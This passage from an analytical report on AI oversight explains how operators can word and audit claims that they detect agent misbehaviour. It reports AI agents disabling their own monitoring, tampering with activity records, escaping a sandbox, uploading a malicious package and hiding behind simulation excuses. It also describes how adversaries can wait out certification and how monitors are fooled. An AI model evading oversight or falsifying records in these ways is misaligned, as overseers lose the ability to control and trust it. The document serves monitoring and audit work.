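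Real contacts aren't random, because instances that work for the same team share files all day, and one popular code repository could connect thousands of them. The operator therefore needs a record of normal contacts for comparison. The signal covers only channels that the operator logs, and only within its own company. Chetan Arora told The Indian Express that when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data, no single company can see the whole interaction, and that good tools for monitoring such interactions don't yet exist.

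### Behaviour that depends on being watched

An instance may behave differently when it classifies its situation as a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this *evaluation awareness* and says it increases with each generation of models. More capable models are better at detecting synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular reaction.

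Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well in tests and badly in use. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases but only 5% to 24% of real ones.

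The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, but in only 23% when they thought it was a test of resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated the genuine warning as a trick. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the result shows that evaluation awareness can bias a measured failure rate in either direction, so an operator can't correct for it by assuming that the true rate is higher.

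The problem is likely to grow. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. He concludes that the models' similar scores on the alignment tests indicate that alignment has worsened. He may be right, but Hsu and Arnesen's result leaves open whether the scores overstate or understate alignment.

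### What certification before deployment cannot exclude

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, works out how much harm can follow if an operator tests a system, certifies it and then stops looking. The adversary in the paper is an outside program that can alter what the AI system reads, such as the responses from its tools. The mathematics is the same if the model itself behaves well until certification. It rests on four assumptions:

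- While the adversary is dormant, everything the evaluator sees follows exactly the same pattern as it would without an adversary. Matching the average failure rate is not enough.
- The adversary learns of the certification before its next chance to act.
- The certification is permanent, and nobody inspects the system afterwards.
- The adversary keeps its access.

Let S be the number of trials before an unattacked system receives its certificate, n the total number of trials including those after certification, and v the chance of a harmful event in each trial when the adversary is active. An adversary that waits for the certificate and then acts in every trial causes on average

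v × E[(n − S)₊]

harmful events, where the bracket is the number of trials left after certification, or zero if there are none. If certification always comes after 20 of 100 trials and v is 50%, the average is 40.

Postponing certification doesn't solve the problem if the certificate then permits H further tasks without inspection. Suppose a system without an adversary has an event rate of p and receives its certificate with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The adversary can then cause an average excess of at least

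H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

With 10,000 tasks, v = 50%, p = 1% and a 95% chance of certification, that is about 4,650 extra events. The proof is that until certification, the evaluator sees the same thing with or without the dormant adversary, so both systems pass equally often. A stricter test reduces the excess only if it also certifies systems without an adversary less often.

The result is consistent with the guarantees of continuous testing. Singh's certificate comes from a likelihood-ratio test. The limit on false certificates still covers behaviour during the assessment, but not after the test has stopped.

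Singh also tested whether an adversary could exploit the gap, using AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an AI agent handles banking tasks. In each of 48 trials, the agent first earned its certificate and then did the same four tasks twice, once with the adversary active and once without. The agent violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks with the adversary active and in none of 191 without it.

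Hiding the certification may not help much. In another experiment, a language model controlled the adversary and received only noisy hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that certification had passed during assessment and a 74% chance afterwards. After certification, it averaged about 2.1 violations per eight-task run, compared with 1.4 when its hints were random. Some outcomes were missing, and the difference could be due to chance under the least favourable assumption about them.

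The obvious remedy is to keep monitoring the agent. Singh compared several arrangements on 48 matched sets of 24 banking tasks run after certification. The main monitor, an e-process, averaged the evidence over many possible failure rates and permanently stopped the agent when the evidence reached 20. The controller knew this rule and could see the current evidence before each task.

| | No monitor | Monitor |
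|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Runs stopped | 0 of 48 | 45 of 48 |
| Tasks carried out per run | 24.00 | 12.21 |

The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 control runs without attacks. It improved safety even against an adversary that knew exactly how it worked, but most of the improvement came from stopping the agent halfway, which also lost half the useful work. Among tasks carried out, the violation rate fell from 50% to about 31% because the controller attacked less often while the monitor was running. Nearly four violations per run still happened, which is too many if a single one does irreversible harm.

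Singh proves an upper limit on the number of violations above a reference rate. The limit holds for any adversary and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks. At the experiment's settings, it is useless for 24 tasks because it allows about 12 violations above the reference rate, and the agent committed 12 in total with no monitor. Over 10,000 tasks, it allows about 290, whereas an unmonitored adversary that attacked every task at the same success rate would commit about 4,500. The guarantee is therefore most useful for a large fleet that can pool evidence over a long period and tolerate some violations.

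The mathematical result applies to any system that meets the four assumptions, including a fleet of AI agents. The experimental figures are much harder to generalise. The agent was a small, older model in a simulated bank, and the controller had orders to cause violations, so the experiments don't measure how often models would choose to cause them without such orders. Singh is the paper's only author and has not released the code or data.

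The monitor's recall was also unrealistically high. It was effectively perfect, because a trusted program told the monitor after every task whether a violation had occurred. A real monitor that recognised half of the violations at random would let roughly twice as many happen before it stopped the agent. If it could not recognise the violations at all, it would never stop the agent, and the limit on violations would no longer apply. Continued monitoring removes the assumption that nobody is watching, but only for misbehaviour that the monitor can detect.

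### Keeping coverage out of the agents' reach

Everything above assumes that the monitor stays on. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during ordinary coding work (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was investigating whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring.

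Such behaviour may not be very rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to examine 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents. In the public part of the data, 1.9% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. At that rate, about 19,000 of the software company's million runs would contain such a case.

A small share of unmonitored runs can greatly reduce d. If 2% of runs lose their monitor, the company could truthfully report 98% coverage. But if 40 of the month's 100 forbidden logins happen in those runs, the monitor misses all 40, and d can't exceed 60%.

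Records that agents can edit cause the same difficulty. Arora said roughly one in five of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had tried to tamper with their own activity records. The outside investigators found falsified commands in only 7% of transcripts, possibly because the two figures count different things. At either rate, an operator can't rely on such records alone.

A detection guarantee holds only if the monitored system cannot change its own monitoring coverage. The operator can protect monitoring settings and logs with credentials that no agent holds, and have its platform automatically attach a monitor to every job, including jobs that agents start. A separate program can compare the jobs that are running with the jobs the monitor receives, and stop any job the monitor is not receiving.

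According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, OpenAI acknowledged a gap in how it enforces monitoring on work that its agents launch. It plans to require a safety case for every category of work, which is a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, and to automatically terminate work that falls short. It has also instructed the AI reviewer that checks its coding agents to block attempts to disable monitoring. The reviewer is a useful second barrier, but it can miss attempts. Denying agents permission to disable monitoring would stop even the attempts nobody notices.

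## How a detection claim should be worded

Suppose the software company tells its customers, "We will detect misbehaviour by any of our agents." A customer could reasonably take this as a promise to catch every bad act by every agent as soon as it happens. But the company could argue that its statement was true even if its monitor had flagged only one bad act in a hundred and nobody had read the flag. The word "any" is also ambiguous, because it can mean "at least one" or "every".

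A complete claim answers ten questions:

1. Which instances does it cover, and on which *surfaces* (the platforms, test environments and other places where instances run)?
2. Which acts count as misbehaviour?
3. Does the operator promise one alarm, recognition of every event, or a limit on the rate?
4. Does detection mean an automated flag or recognition by a person?
5. How likely is detection?
6. How long can it take?
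7. Will the operator identify the instance?
8. How often will there be false alarms?
9. What does the claim assume?
10. When does it expire?

### Rewriting the sentence

The company starts by replacing "any of our agents" with "any instance on our bug-fixing platform, or any subagent it starts". Customers can no longer assume that the claim covers security tests or experiments on an employee's laptop, and the company can't later say that it excluded a subagent. Coverage can vary widely within one operator. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two reported cases. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) that Anthropic's coverage figures apply to its "most-used internal platform" and OpenAI's to "most" deployment settings. Naming a platform is more informative than saying "most",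 because readers can work out whether a particular instance is included.

In the reworded claim, "misbehaviour" becomes "logging in with a password or key that its task did not assign to it". This makes clear that the company is not also looking for deleted files or misleading reports. The company also cannot leave out a login because the instance meant well. Each login counts as a separate event, even when one instance logs in repeatedly.

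A clearer version of "We will detect" is "if this happens, even once, a member of our security team will recognise at least one such login". "At least one" shows that the company isn't promising to catch every event. "Even once" means the claim must hold after a single event, so the company can't quote a probability that it reaches only after many. Naming the security team stops the company from counting flags that nobody read. In the earlier monitoring example, the monitor flagged 72% of events (90% coverage times 80% recall), but people recognised only about 45%. If the company left "detect" undefined, it could advertise the 72%. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends separately reporting the share of constructed attacks that reach human review and the share of those that the reviewers escalate.

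Adding a time limit lowers the number again. If nine in ten of the recognised logins are recognised within 24 hours, the company can promise a 40% chance within that time. It also has to define when the clock starts and stops. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response into three lags: from the act to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the remedy. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet, the first two lags took about 18 minutes together, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. "Under 20 minutes" and "under three hours" would both describe that response accurately, but a customer worried about continuing damage needs the second figure. The software company's clock runs from the login until the login is recognised, so its claim doesn't cover how soon the company will stop the instance.

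The company then adds that it may not be able to tell which instance logged in. Without this caveat, a customer might expect to learn whether the instance had been working on their code. With a limit on false alarms, the company can't meet the promise by sounding an alarm every day.

The 40% also rests on assumptions. The company measured it with kinds of login that it already knew about, and on instances that could not switch off the monitor. Stating this prevents anyone from applying the figure to an unfamiliar kind of attack. An expiry date prevents the company from quoting it after a new model has replaced the one it tested. The complete alarm promise reads:

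> This claim covers every instance on our bug-fixing platform, and any subagent it starts, from 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027. If any of them logs in, even once, with a password or key that its task did not assign to it, there is at least a 40% chance that a member of our security team will recognise such a login within 24 hours. We may be unable to tell which instance did it. We expect no more than one false alarm in the three months. The 40% applies to kinds of login we have tested, and we assume that instances cannot switch off the monitor or edit its records. This claim ends early if we change the model, the monitor or the instances' access.

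This is much less impressive than the original sentence, but a customer can act on it. For example, a customer that finds 40% too low could keep its own record of logins or refuse to give the instances access to its systems.

The company can't turn this into an every-event promise by changing "at least one" to "every". With a 40% chance per login, it would catch all of five independent logins about 1% of the time. It needs a narrower definition and a better detector. Suppose the account server can recognise connections from the agents' network, and tests show that the company misses no more than one in 1,000 logins with a staff password from there. It could then promise:

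> From 1 December 2026 to 28 February 2027, a member of our security team will recognise each login to our account server that comes from the agents' network and uses a staff password, and will identify the instance responsible, within 24 hours. If there are no more than 50 such logins, we have at least a 95% chance of doing this for all of them. We expect no more than ten false alarms in that period. This assumes that instances can reach the server only through the agents' network and cannot edit its log. The claim ends early if we change the network, the server or the way we issue passwords.

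The chance of missing at least one of the 50 logins is at most 50 × 0.1%, or 5%, whether or not the misses are independent. Bonferroni's correction uses the same bound. The cap of 50 is essential, because no fixed detection probability below 100% per login would be enough to make the same promise for an unlimited number of logins.

### Percentages that sound alike

Coverage, the share of activity a monitor reads, is easy to mistake for recall, the share of misbehaviour it flags. If the company's monitor reads 98% of the fleet's activity but flags only 30% of the misbehaviour in it, the company could truthfully advertise 98% coverage while missing about 71 of every 100 forbidden logins. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats coverage and accuracy as separate questions for this reason. It cites METR's finding that basic jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model ignore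 its rules, reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors even when METR warned the monitor about the attack, a failure that reading more transcripts would not have fixed.

A 95% confidence bound on a rate is also different from a 95% chance of detection. If a perfect examiner checks 3,000 of the company's million transcripts and finds none bad, the rule of three lets the company state with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 is bad. But if the million contained a single bad transcript, the audit had only a 0.3% chance of finding it. The chance of finding at least one was 26% if there were 100 bad transcripts, and reached 95% only if there were about 1,000. A customer who takes "95% confidence" to mean a 95% chance of noticing a single stolen password overestimates that chance by a factor of more than 300.

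The third mistake is to read a probability per event as a probability per year. If a process catches each event with probability 0.9 and there are 20 independent events in a year, it catches all of them with probability 0.9^20, or 12%. The probabilities also multiply when a claim is renewed each quarter. If the company has a 95% chance of catching every event in any one quarter, and the quarters are independent, it has an 81% chance of catching every event in the year.

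### A precedent from nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA acknowledges that it can't provide absolute assurance and describes performance targets that combine a quantity of material, a period of time and a probability of detection.

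The unit is the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. The time limit is based on the *conversion time*, the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb components. The quantities and conversion times in the table are from the IAEA's 2022 glossary, and the detection goals are from the 2001 edition. Those goals apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities.

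| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal in 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In 2001 the IAEA planned its inspections with detection probabilities of 90% ("high") or 20% ("low"). By 2022 it had added a medium level of 50%. It usually set the false-alarm probability at 5% or less in 2001, and in 2022 it gave 1% as an example. A complete detection goal could be a 90% chance of detecting, within a month, the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium, with a 1% chance of a false alarm.

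The IAEA's detection probability combines the chance of selecting a falsified item with the chance that the measurement identifies it as false. In an audit of AI instances, these correspond to sampling and recall. The agency warns that it may achieve a lower detection probability than it chose, because measurements can miss a falsified item.

The IAEA cautiously assumes that anyone diverting nuclear material follows a plan with "minimal risk of discovery", according to a definition quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. An AI operator whose detection figures hold only if its instances don't try to hide their misbehaviour is making a much more favourable assumption.

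The agency also limits the scope of its public conclusions. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reported that, for India, Israel and Pakistan that year, the agency vouched only for material, facilities and items "to which safeguards had been applied". Scope can matter more than the percentages. Inspections of declared facilities were not designed to find undeclared nuclear material and activities, and the IAEA strengthened its system in the 1990s after these were discovered in some states. An AI operator's claim has the same gap when an instance runs outside the surfaces the claim names.

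The main weakness of the analogy is that AI misbehaviour has no agreed unit. Nuclear inspectors benefit from the fact that a diverter needs kilograms of material. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion, and D is the number of items that a diverter would have to falsify to obtain a significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg, a diverter has to empty 16 of them, so inspectors need to check only 135 for a 90% chance of selecting at least one empty container. If a single transcript among 1,000 contains a forbidden login, D is 1 and an auditor has to check 900.

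Quantities of plutonium can also be added and compared, since 8 kg is as dangerous in one country as in another. Counting forbidden logins doesn't measure their harm, because one that exposes a customer database could be worse than a thousand harmless ones. A company can define classes of severity and make a separate claim for each, but its figures are comparable with another company's only if both use the same classes.

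Time limits are also harder to set. Converting plutonium takes at least days, but an AI instance may copy a database seconds after logging in. A promise that a person will recognise the misbehaviour can't help when it happens that fast.

### How much of the claim to publish

A precise public claim could help someone evade detection. An employee who reads that the company monitors its bug-fixing platform may run a forbidden job elsewhere. A model could do the same if it came across the claim while working or in its training data. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the monitor's findings out of the agent's reach, but says the controls must still work if the agent realises it is being monitored.

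That last condition weakens the case for secrecy. Instances that work on a company's own code may discover how its monitoring works even if the company doesn't publish the details. If the 40% figure holds only while the instances don't know how the monitoring works, the company has to list that among its assumptions.

Vague claims also prevent outsiders from judging whether the monitoring is good enough. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't assess the overall effectiveness of Anthropic's and OpenAI's offline monitoring from what the companies have published. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that judging whether the IAEA can cope with more facilities requires clear and transparent standards. Because the IAEA publishes its figures, readers can see from the table that its one-month goal for plutonium metal is longer than the seven to ten days needed to convert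 it. They couldn't have seen this problem if the goal were only "timely detection", without numbers.

Publishing strong figures may also discourage misconduct. The IAEA expects the risk of early detection to deter states, and to deter them more as its detection capabilities improve, though it considers the effect essentially impossible to quantify. The risk of detection may deter a company's employees too, but it's much less clear whether it would deter AI models.

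Some parts of a claim are also more dangerous to publish than others. A table of sampling rates shows which logins are checked least often, whereas a 40% chance of detection doesn't reveal which logins the company misses. The IAEA similarly publishes its quantities, probability levels and definitions but keeps its inspection plans for each state internal. It also carries out some inspections at random or without notice.

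An operator could likewise publish a summary that answers all ten questions and put the details in a confidential annex. The annex would contain the sampling rate for each kind of traffic, the monitor's instructions and alarm thresholds, the test transcripts and the known blind spots. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report confidentially to government, alongside or instead of reporting publicly, and that independent examiners check what they report. The annex is useful only if its readers see the important parts. Pistillo and colleagues complain that most of the decisive evidence was redacted in the most extensive independent assessment so far.

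Confidential documents can also become public. The IAEA marked its *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) for official use only and restricted its distribution, but a copy is on the website Arms Control Law. An operator should therefore keep its annex where no instance can read it, and be ready to change sampling rates and thresholds if the annex leaks.

The annex must not contain exceptions that make the public summary misleading. If the company knows of a blind spot that lowers the chance of detection from 40% to 25%, it can keep the nature of the blind spot confidential but must publish the 25% figure.

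## How a detection claim can be verified

An outsider can't judge a detection figure from its wording. The software company says it has at least a 40% chance of recognising a forbidden login within 24 hours. It may have measured this on hundreds of realistic cases, or on a dozen that any monitor would catch. To test the figure, an auditor can check how much of the fleet's work the monitor read, plant test cases, estimate how many real events nobody found, and run old incidents through the current system.

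### Comparing the monitor's log with an independent count

The monitor's own log can't establish coverage, because it contains only the runs that reached the monitor. The auditor needs a list from a system that records every run whether or not a monitor reads it, such as the billing records or the scheduler that assigns computers to jobs. The auditor then

1. takes every run identifier from that list;
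2. looks for it in the monitor's log of completed reviews;
3. asks the company to explain each run without a match;
4. calculates coverage separately for each surface, model and level of access.

Matching identifiers is safer than comparing totals. If the monitor reads 50,000 runs twice and misses 50,000 others, both systems will show a million.

Coverage also depends on whether it is measured in runs or tokens. Suppose the billing records list a million runs and the monitor reviewed 970,000 of them. Coverage is 97% of runs, but if the 30,000 unreviewed runs were long and produced 15% of all tokens, it is only 85% of tokens. An instance has more opportunities to misbehave in a long run, so a company that quotes only the 97% figure probably gives too favourable an impression.

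An auditor without access to the full records can draw 300 runs at random from the billing list and ask for the monitor's verdict on each. If all 300 have verdicts, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that the monitor covered at least 99% of runs. Supporting a claim of 99.9% coverage takes about 3,000 runs, again with none missing a verdict.

Billing records may omit work that nobody charges for, and agents can start such work themselves. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI has seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Records of processor use are harder to bypass than billing records, because any deployment on the company's computers uses processors.

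Without a full list of runs, a search can miss transcripts, as Anthropic's first scan for cybersecurity incidents missed those containing the January incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan relied on AI agents to search, partly for speed, and that all four incidents Anthropic eventually found came from evaluations built by the same outside partner. If Anthropic had compared a full list of that partner's runs with the transcripts it had searched, it might have found the missing set weeks earlier.

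### Checking OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026, OpenAI said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, and that most of the rest came from custom or local setups. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. The two figures cover different periods and may count different things, so they may not conflict.

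Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, also reports the reviewers' estimate that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was *eligible* for monitoring, meaning that the system was supposed to review it. For agents that used OpenAI's models through another internal channel, the Responses API, they estimated between 75% and 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* applies this second range to all of OpenAI's internal agent traffic. The range doesn't cover Codex, but a reader of that article could easily conclude that the 99.9% figure was wrong by about six percentage points or more.

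| Figure | Traffic | What the figure counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Internal coding | Monitored, according to OpenAI | March |
| 99.2% | Internal Codex | Eligible for monitoring | Before the expansion that began in July |
| About 10% | Codex traffic due for monitoring | Possibly never reviewed | May to July |
| 75–94% | Internal agents on the Responses API, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 | Eligible for monitoring | Before the expansion that began in July |

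The first three rows are the most closely comparable. If 99.2% of Codex traffic was eligible and the system reviewed 90% of that, it reviewed about 89% of all Codex traffic. This doesn't prove that the March figure was false, since the fault may have appeared later. But if OpenAI meant "eligible" when it said "monitored", its figure could have been correct in March and still have overstated coverage.

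The gap was also not spread evenly. Diario TI reports that the monitor had not been reviewing the points where an agent condenses its earlier context, which happens in long runs. If misbehaviour is more common in long runs, the gap lowered d by more than 10%.

A small audit would probably have found the problem. With 10% of the traffic unreviewed, a random sample of 29 pieces would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that the monitor never read. If only 0.1% had been unreviewed, the chance would have been 3%.

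By late October, OpenAI said the system covered all internal Codex traffic, and in November it extended this claim to "all internal deployments that use tools". The outside reviewers had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so their findings neither support nor contradict these broader claims. The reviewers haven't verified the repairs either. METR first reported OpenAI's statement that it had fixed everything, then revised its summary on 29 October to say that one repair was still under way.

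### When no flags means no monitor

A company may take a lack of flags as good news when the monitor is switched off. For example, Anthropic's human-feedback platforms ran for eleven months without classifiers for dangerous biology requests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges there between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use disabled both the classifiers and the logging of their flags.

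Comparing the number of exchanges with the number of classifier verdicts would have revealed the gap at once, because there were no verdicts. Planting one request a day would also have revealed it, because the first would have gone through unblocked. But someone would have had to think of checking those platforms. Anthropic had not considered them as a possible source of risk in its first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low".

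To find out what it had missed, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had written on the platforms in those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is reassuring, but the staff read only transcripts that the model had flagged, so they could find false alarms but not misses. Reading a random sample of the rest would have helped little, because even 3,000 clean exchanges would be compatible with about 133,000 bad ones among 133 million. Anthropic could learn more from the deliberate tests. If it knows how many of them contained dangerous requests, it can estimate the model's recall from the share of those that Sonnet 5 flagged. Anthropic concluded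 that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge.

### Planting cases with a known answer

An auditor can measure recall with a *seeded test*, by putting constructed transcripts of misbehaviour through the monitoring process and counting how many it catches. The auditor can't measure it from ordinary traffic, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour that traffic contains. A process with 99% recall would catch 300 out of 300 constructed transcripts about 5% of the time (0.99^300), and one with lower recall would do so even less often. Catching all 300 therefore supports a recall of at least 99% with 95% confidence, which is the rule of three applied to misses.

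| Misses in 300 tests | Recall that the result supports with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 96.5% |
| 30 | about 87% |

To support a claim of 99% detection with 95% confidence, an auditor needs 473 tests if one miss is allowed and 628 if two are. The auditor has to fix the number of tests beforehand. A company that keeps adding tests until the result looks good is more likely to pass by chance, just as repeatedly checking a p-value during an experiment makes a false positive more likely.

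These figures apply only to misbehaviour like that in the tests. Suppose the auditor writes ten stories about stolen passwords and has a model produce 30 versions of each. If the monitor catches either all versions of a story or none, the 300 tests contain only ten independent results. Ten successes out of ten support a recall of at least 74% for stories of that type, not the 99% that 300 independent successes would support. They provide no evidence about sabotaged code or any shared blind spot that the auditor didn't think of.

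A realistic test of a monitor has to include the excuses that a misbehaving model would write, because omitting them can greatly change the measured recall. When Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an evaluation at Anthropic, it went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic says that the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. METR found that Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when given that reasoning and about 50% without it. If an auditor had built seeded tests from the commands alone, the estimated recall would have been about fifty times what the monitor achieved when given the reasoning.

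A monitor that flags only 1% of harmful actions can still catch the incident. If the flags were independent, a run with 300 harmful actions would have a 95% chance of at least one flag. They probably weren't independent, because the same excuse appeared repeatedly. An auditor should therefore report recall per incident as well as per action, and state which material the monitor could read.

Developers can also fit a monitor to its tests, which can make it look better than it is. OpenAI evaluates its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. But OpenAI acknowledged, according to Diario TI, that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol. An auditor can guard against this problem by holding back some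 tests until the company has finished adjusting the monitor.

The tests also have to pass through the same stages as real events. If an auditor hands a transcript directly to the monitor, the result doesn't measure coverage, the later filters or the human reviewers. To test all of these, the auditor can start a harmless job on the ordinary platform, such as one that logs in to a decoy account. The reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests, or they may read them more carefully than usual.

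To confirm the software company's 40% claim, a test has to show a detection rate somewhat above 40%. If an auditor plants 100 forbidden logins over the three months and the security team recognises 41 of them within 24 hours, the true rate could still be as low as about 33%. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the team would have to recognise at least 49 of 100 planted logins, or 426 of 1,000. A company that wants outsiders to confirm its claim should therefore promise somewhat less than its own best estimate.

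### Estimating the events that nobody found

Seeded tests measure how the process handles constructed cases. To estimate how many real events escaped detection, an auditor can compare the events found by two independent methods. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose the software company's monitor finds 40 forbidden logins and a separate review of server logs finds 30, of which 24 are in both lists. The monitor found 24 of the server review's 30, so its recall appears to be 80%. If its 40 logins are 80% of the total, the total is 50:

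estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 46 different logins out of an estimated total of about 50, so about four are on neither list. Chance alone makes that total uncertain, with a plausible range of about 46 to 55.

The larger uncertainty is whether the two methods are independent. If both find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 100 logins, 40 obvious and 60 subtle, and each method independently finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each then finds 42 on average, with 33 in common. The formula gives about 53, little more than half the true number. Logins that neither method can detect don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

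The opposite error, an overestimate, occurs when the two methods tend to catch different cases, or when poor records prevent the auditor from recognising that two findings are the same event. If the auditor missed four of the 24 matches, the estimate would rise from 50 to 60.

OpenAI's other claim in March 2026 was effectively a comparison of this kind. The company said that its monitor had flagged everything that employees had independently reported, along with other cases. Employees are likely to notice and report mainly the obvious cases, so the monitor could have missed subtler ones even though the formula implies that it missed nothing. The strength of the claim also depends heavily on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged ten out of ten reported cases, its recall for cases of that kind is at least 74% with 95% confidence, but if it flagged three out of three, the lower bound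 is only 37%.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts found the four incidents it already knew about and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four known incidents supports a recall of at least 47%, but that bound is generous because Anthropic designed the search after learning what the incidents looked like. Given this result, a large number of similar incidents is unlikely, but the search could have missed a few.

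### Running old incidents through a new system

In a *replay*, the company feeds the record of a past incident to its current monitors and checks when they would have raised an alarm. Replays use real misbehaviour, including the clutter and odd reasoning that an auditor might leave out of a constructed test.

OpenAI replayed the attack on Hugging Face after expanding its monitoring. Business Today reports that the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This would have left plenty of time to stop the evaluation. However, Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

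OpenAI had expanded the system because of this incident, so failure would have been surprising. Statistically, one success in one trial supports a recall of at least 5% with 95% confidence. Some of the improvement also came from running the misalignment monitors at all, since OpenAI had not run them in the original evaluation. Even the old monitors might have caught the agents if they had been on.

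A replay also tests the process only up to the alert, so it doesn't show how staff would have responded. OpenAI's on-call staff had received a warning about the same evaluation on 27 June and let it continue. An alert 30 hours before the breach would have prevented it only if the person who received it had responded differently. The agents' behaviour in a replay is also fixed, but agents that noticed the new monitoring might have behaved differently.

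A company can make a replay more convincing in several ways:

- It can freeze the monitor and test it on incidents that its developers didn't use when adjusting it, preferably incidents from another company.
- It can remove the most obvious clues, such as a sentence in which the agent admits to breaking the rules, and see whether the monitor still raises the alarm.
- It can mix the incident with a large number of harmless runs and report how many of those set off an alarm too. Without that number, a monitor that flagged everything would pass.

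The September case, in which OpenAI took at most 15 minutes to catch a model reaching the internet, is better evidence than the replay because the monitors were running live on a new event and a person responded, though it is only one case.

### What GovAI wants companies to report

GovAI's 2026 study of offline monitoring, written during one of its winter fellowships, asks AI companies to publish results from most of these checks. Its five recommendations are to

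1. report the share of model outputs that a monitor reads, for each type of deployment;
2. report the share of synthetic attack transcripts that reach human review;
3. report the share of those that the reviewers escalate;
4. report the time between an attack and its detection;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the attacks a misaligned model might really carry out.

An outsider can estimate d by multiplying the first three numbers, assuming that misbehaviour is no more common in the unread outputs.

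At the time of the study, Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks survived the later filters. This omission is serious because Anthropic found that its filters removed most of the true positives in two cases. OpenAI reported only that its monitor flagged everything that employees flagged. According to Diario TI, Google DeepMind has proposed similar measures: coverage, ability to detect and response time.

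GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to verify. A company can count its test attacks, but whether they resemble real ones is a matter of judgment, and the company that writes the tests has an interest in the answer. Letting outside reviewers write some of the tests would help. So would publishing the number of tests and the false-alarm rate, which GovAI's list omits. Without the number of tests, "100% of attacks reached human review" could refer to only five transcripts.

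### What outside reviewers can see and say

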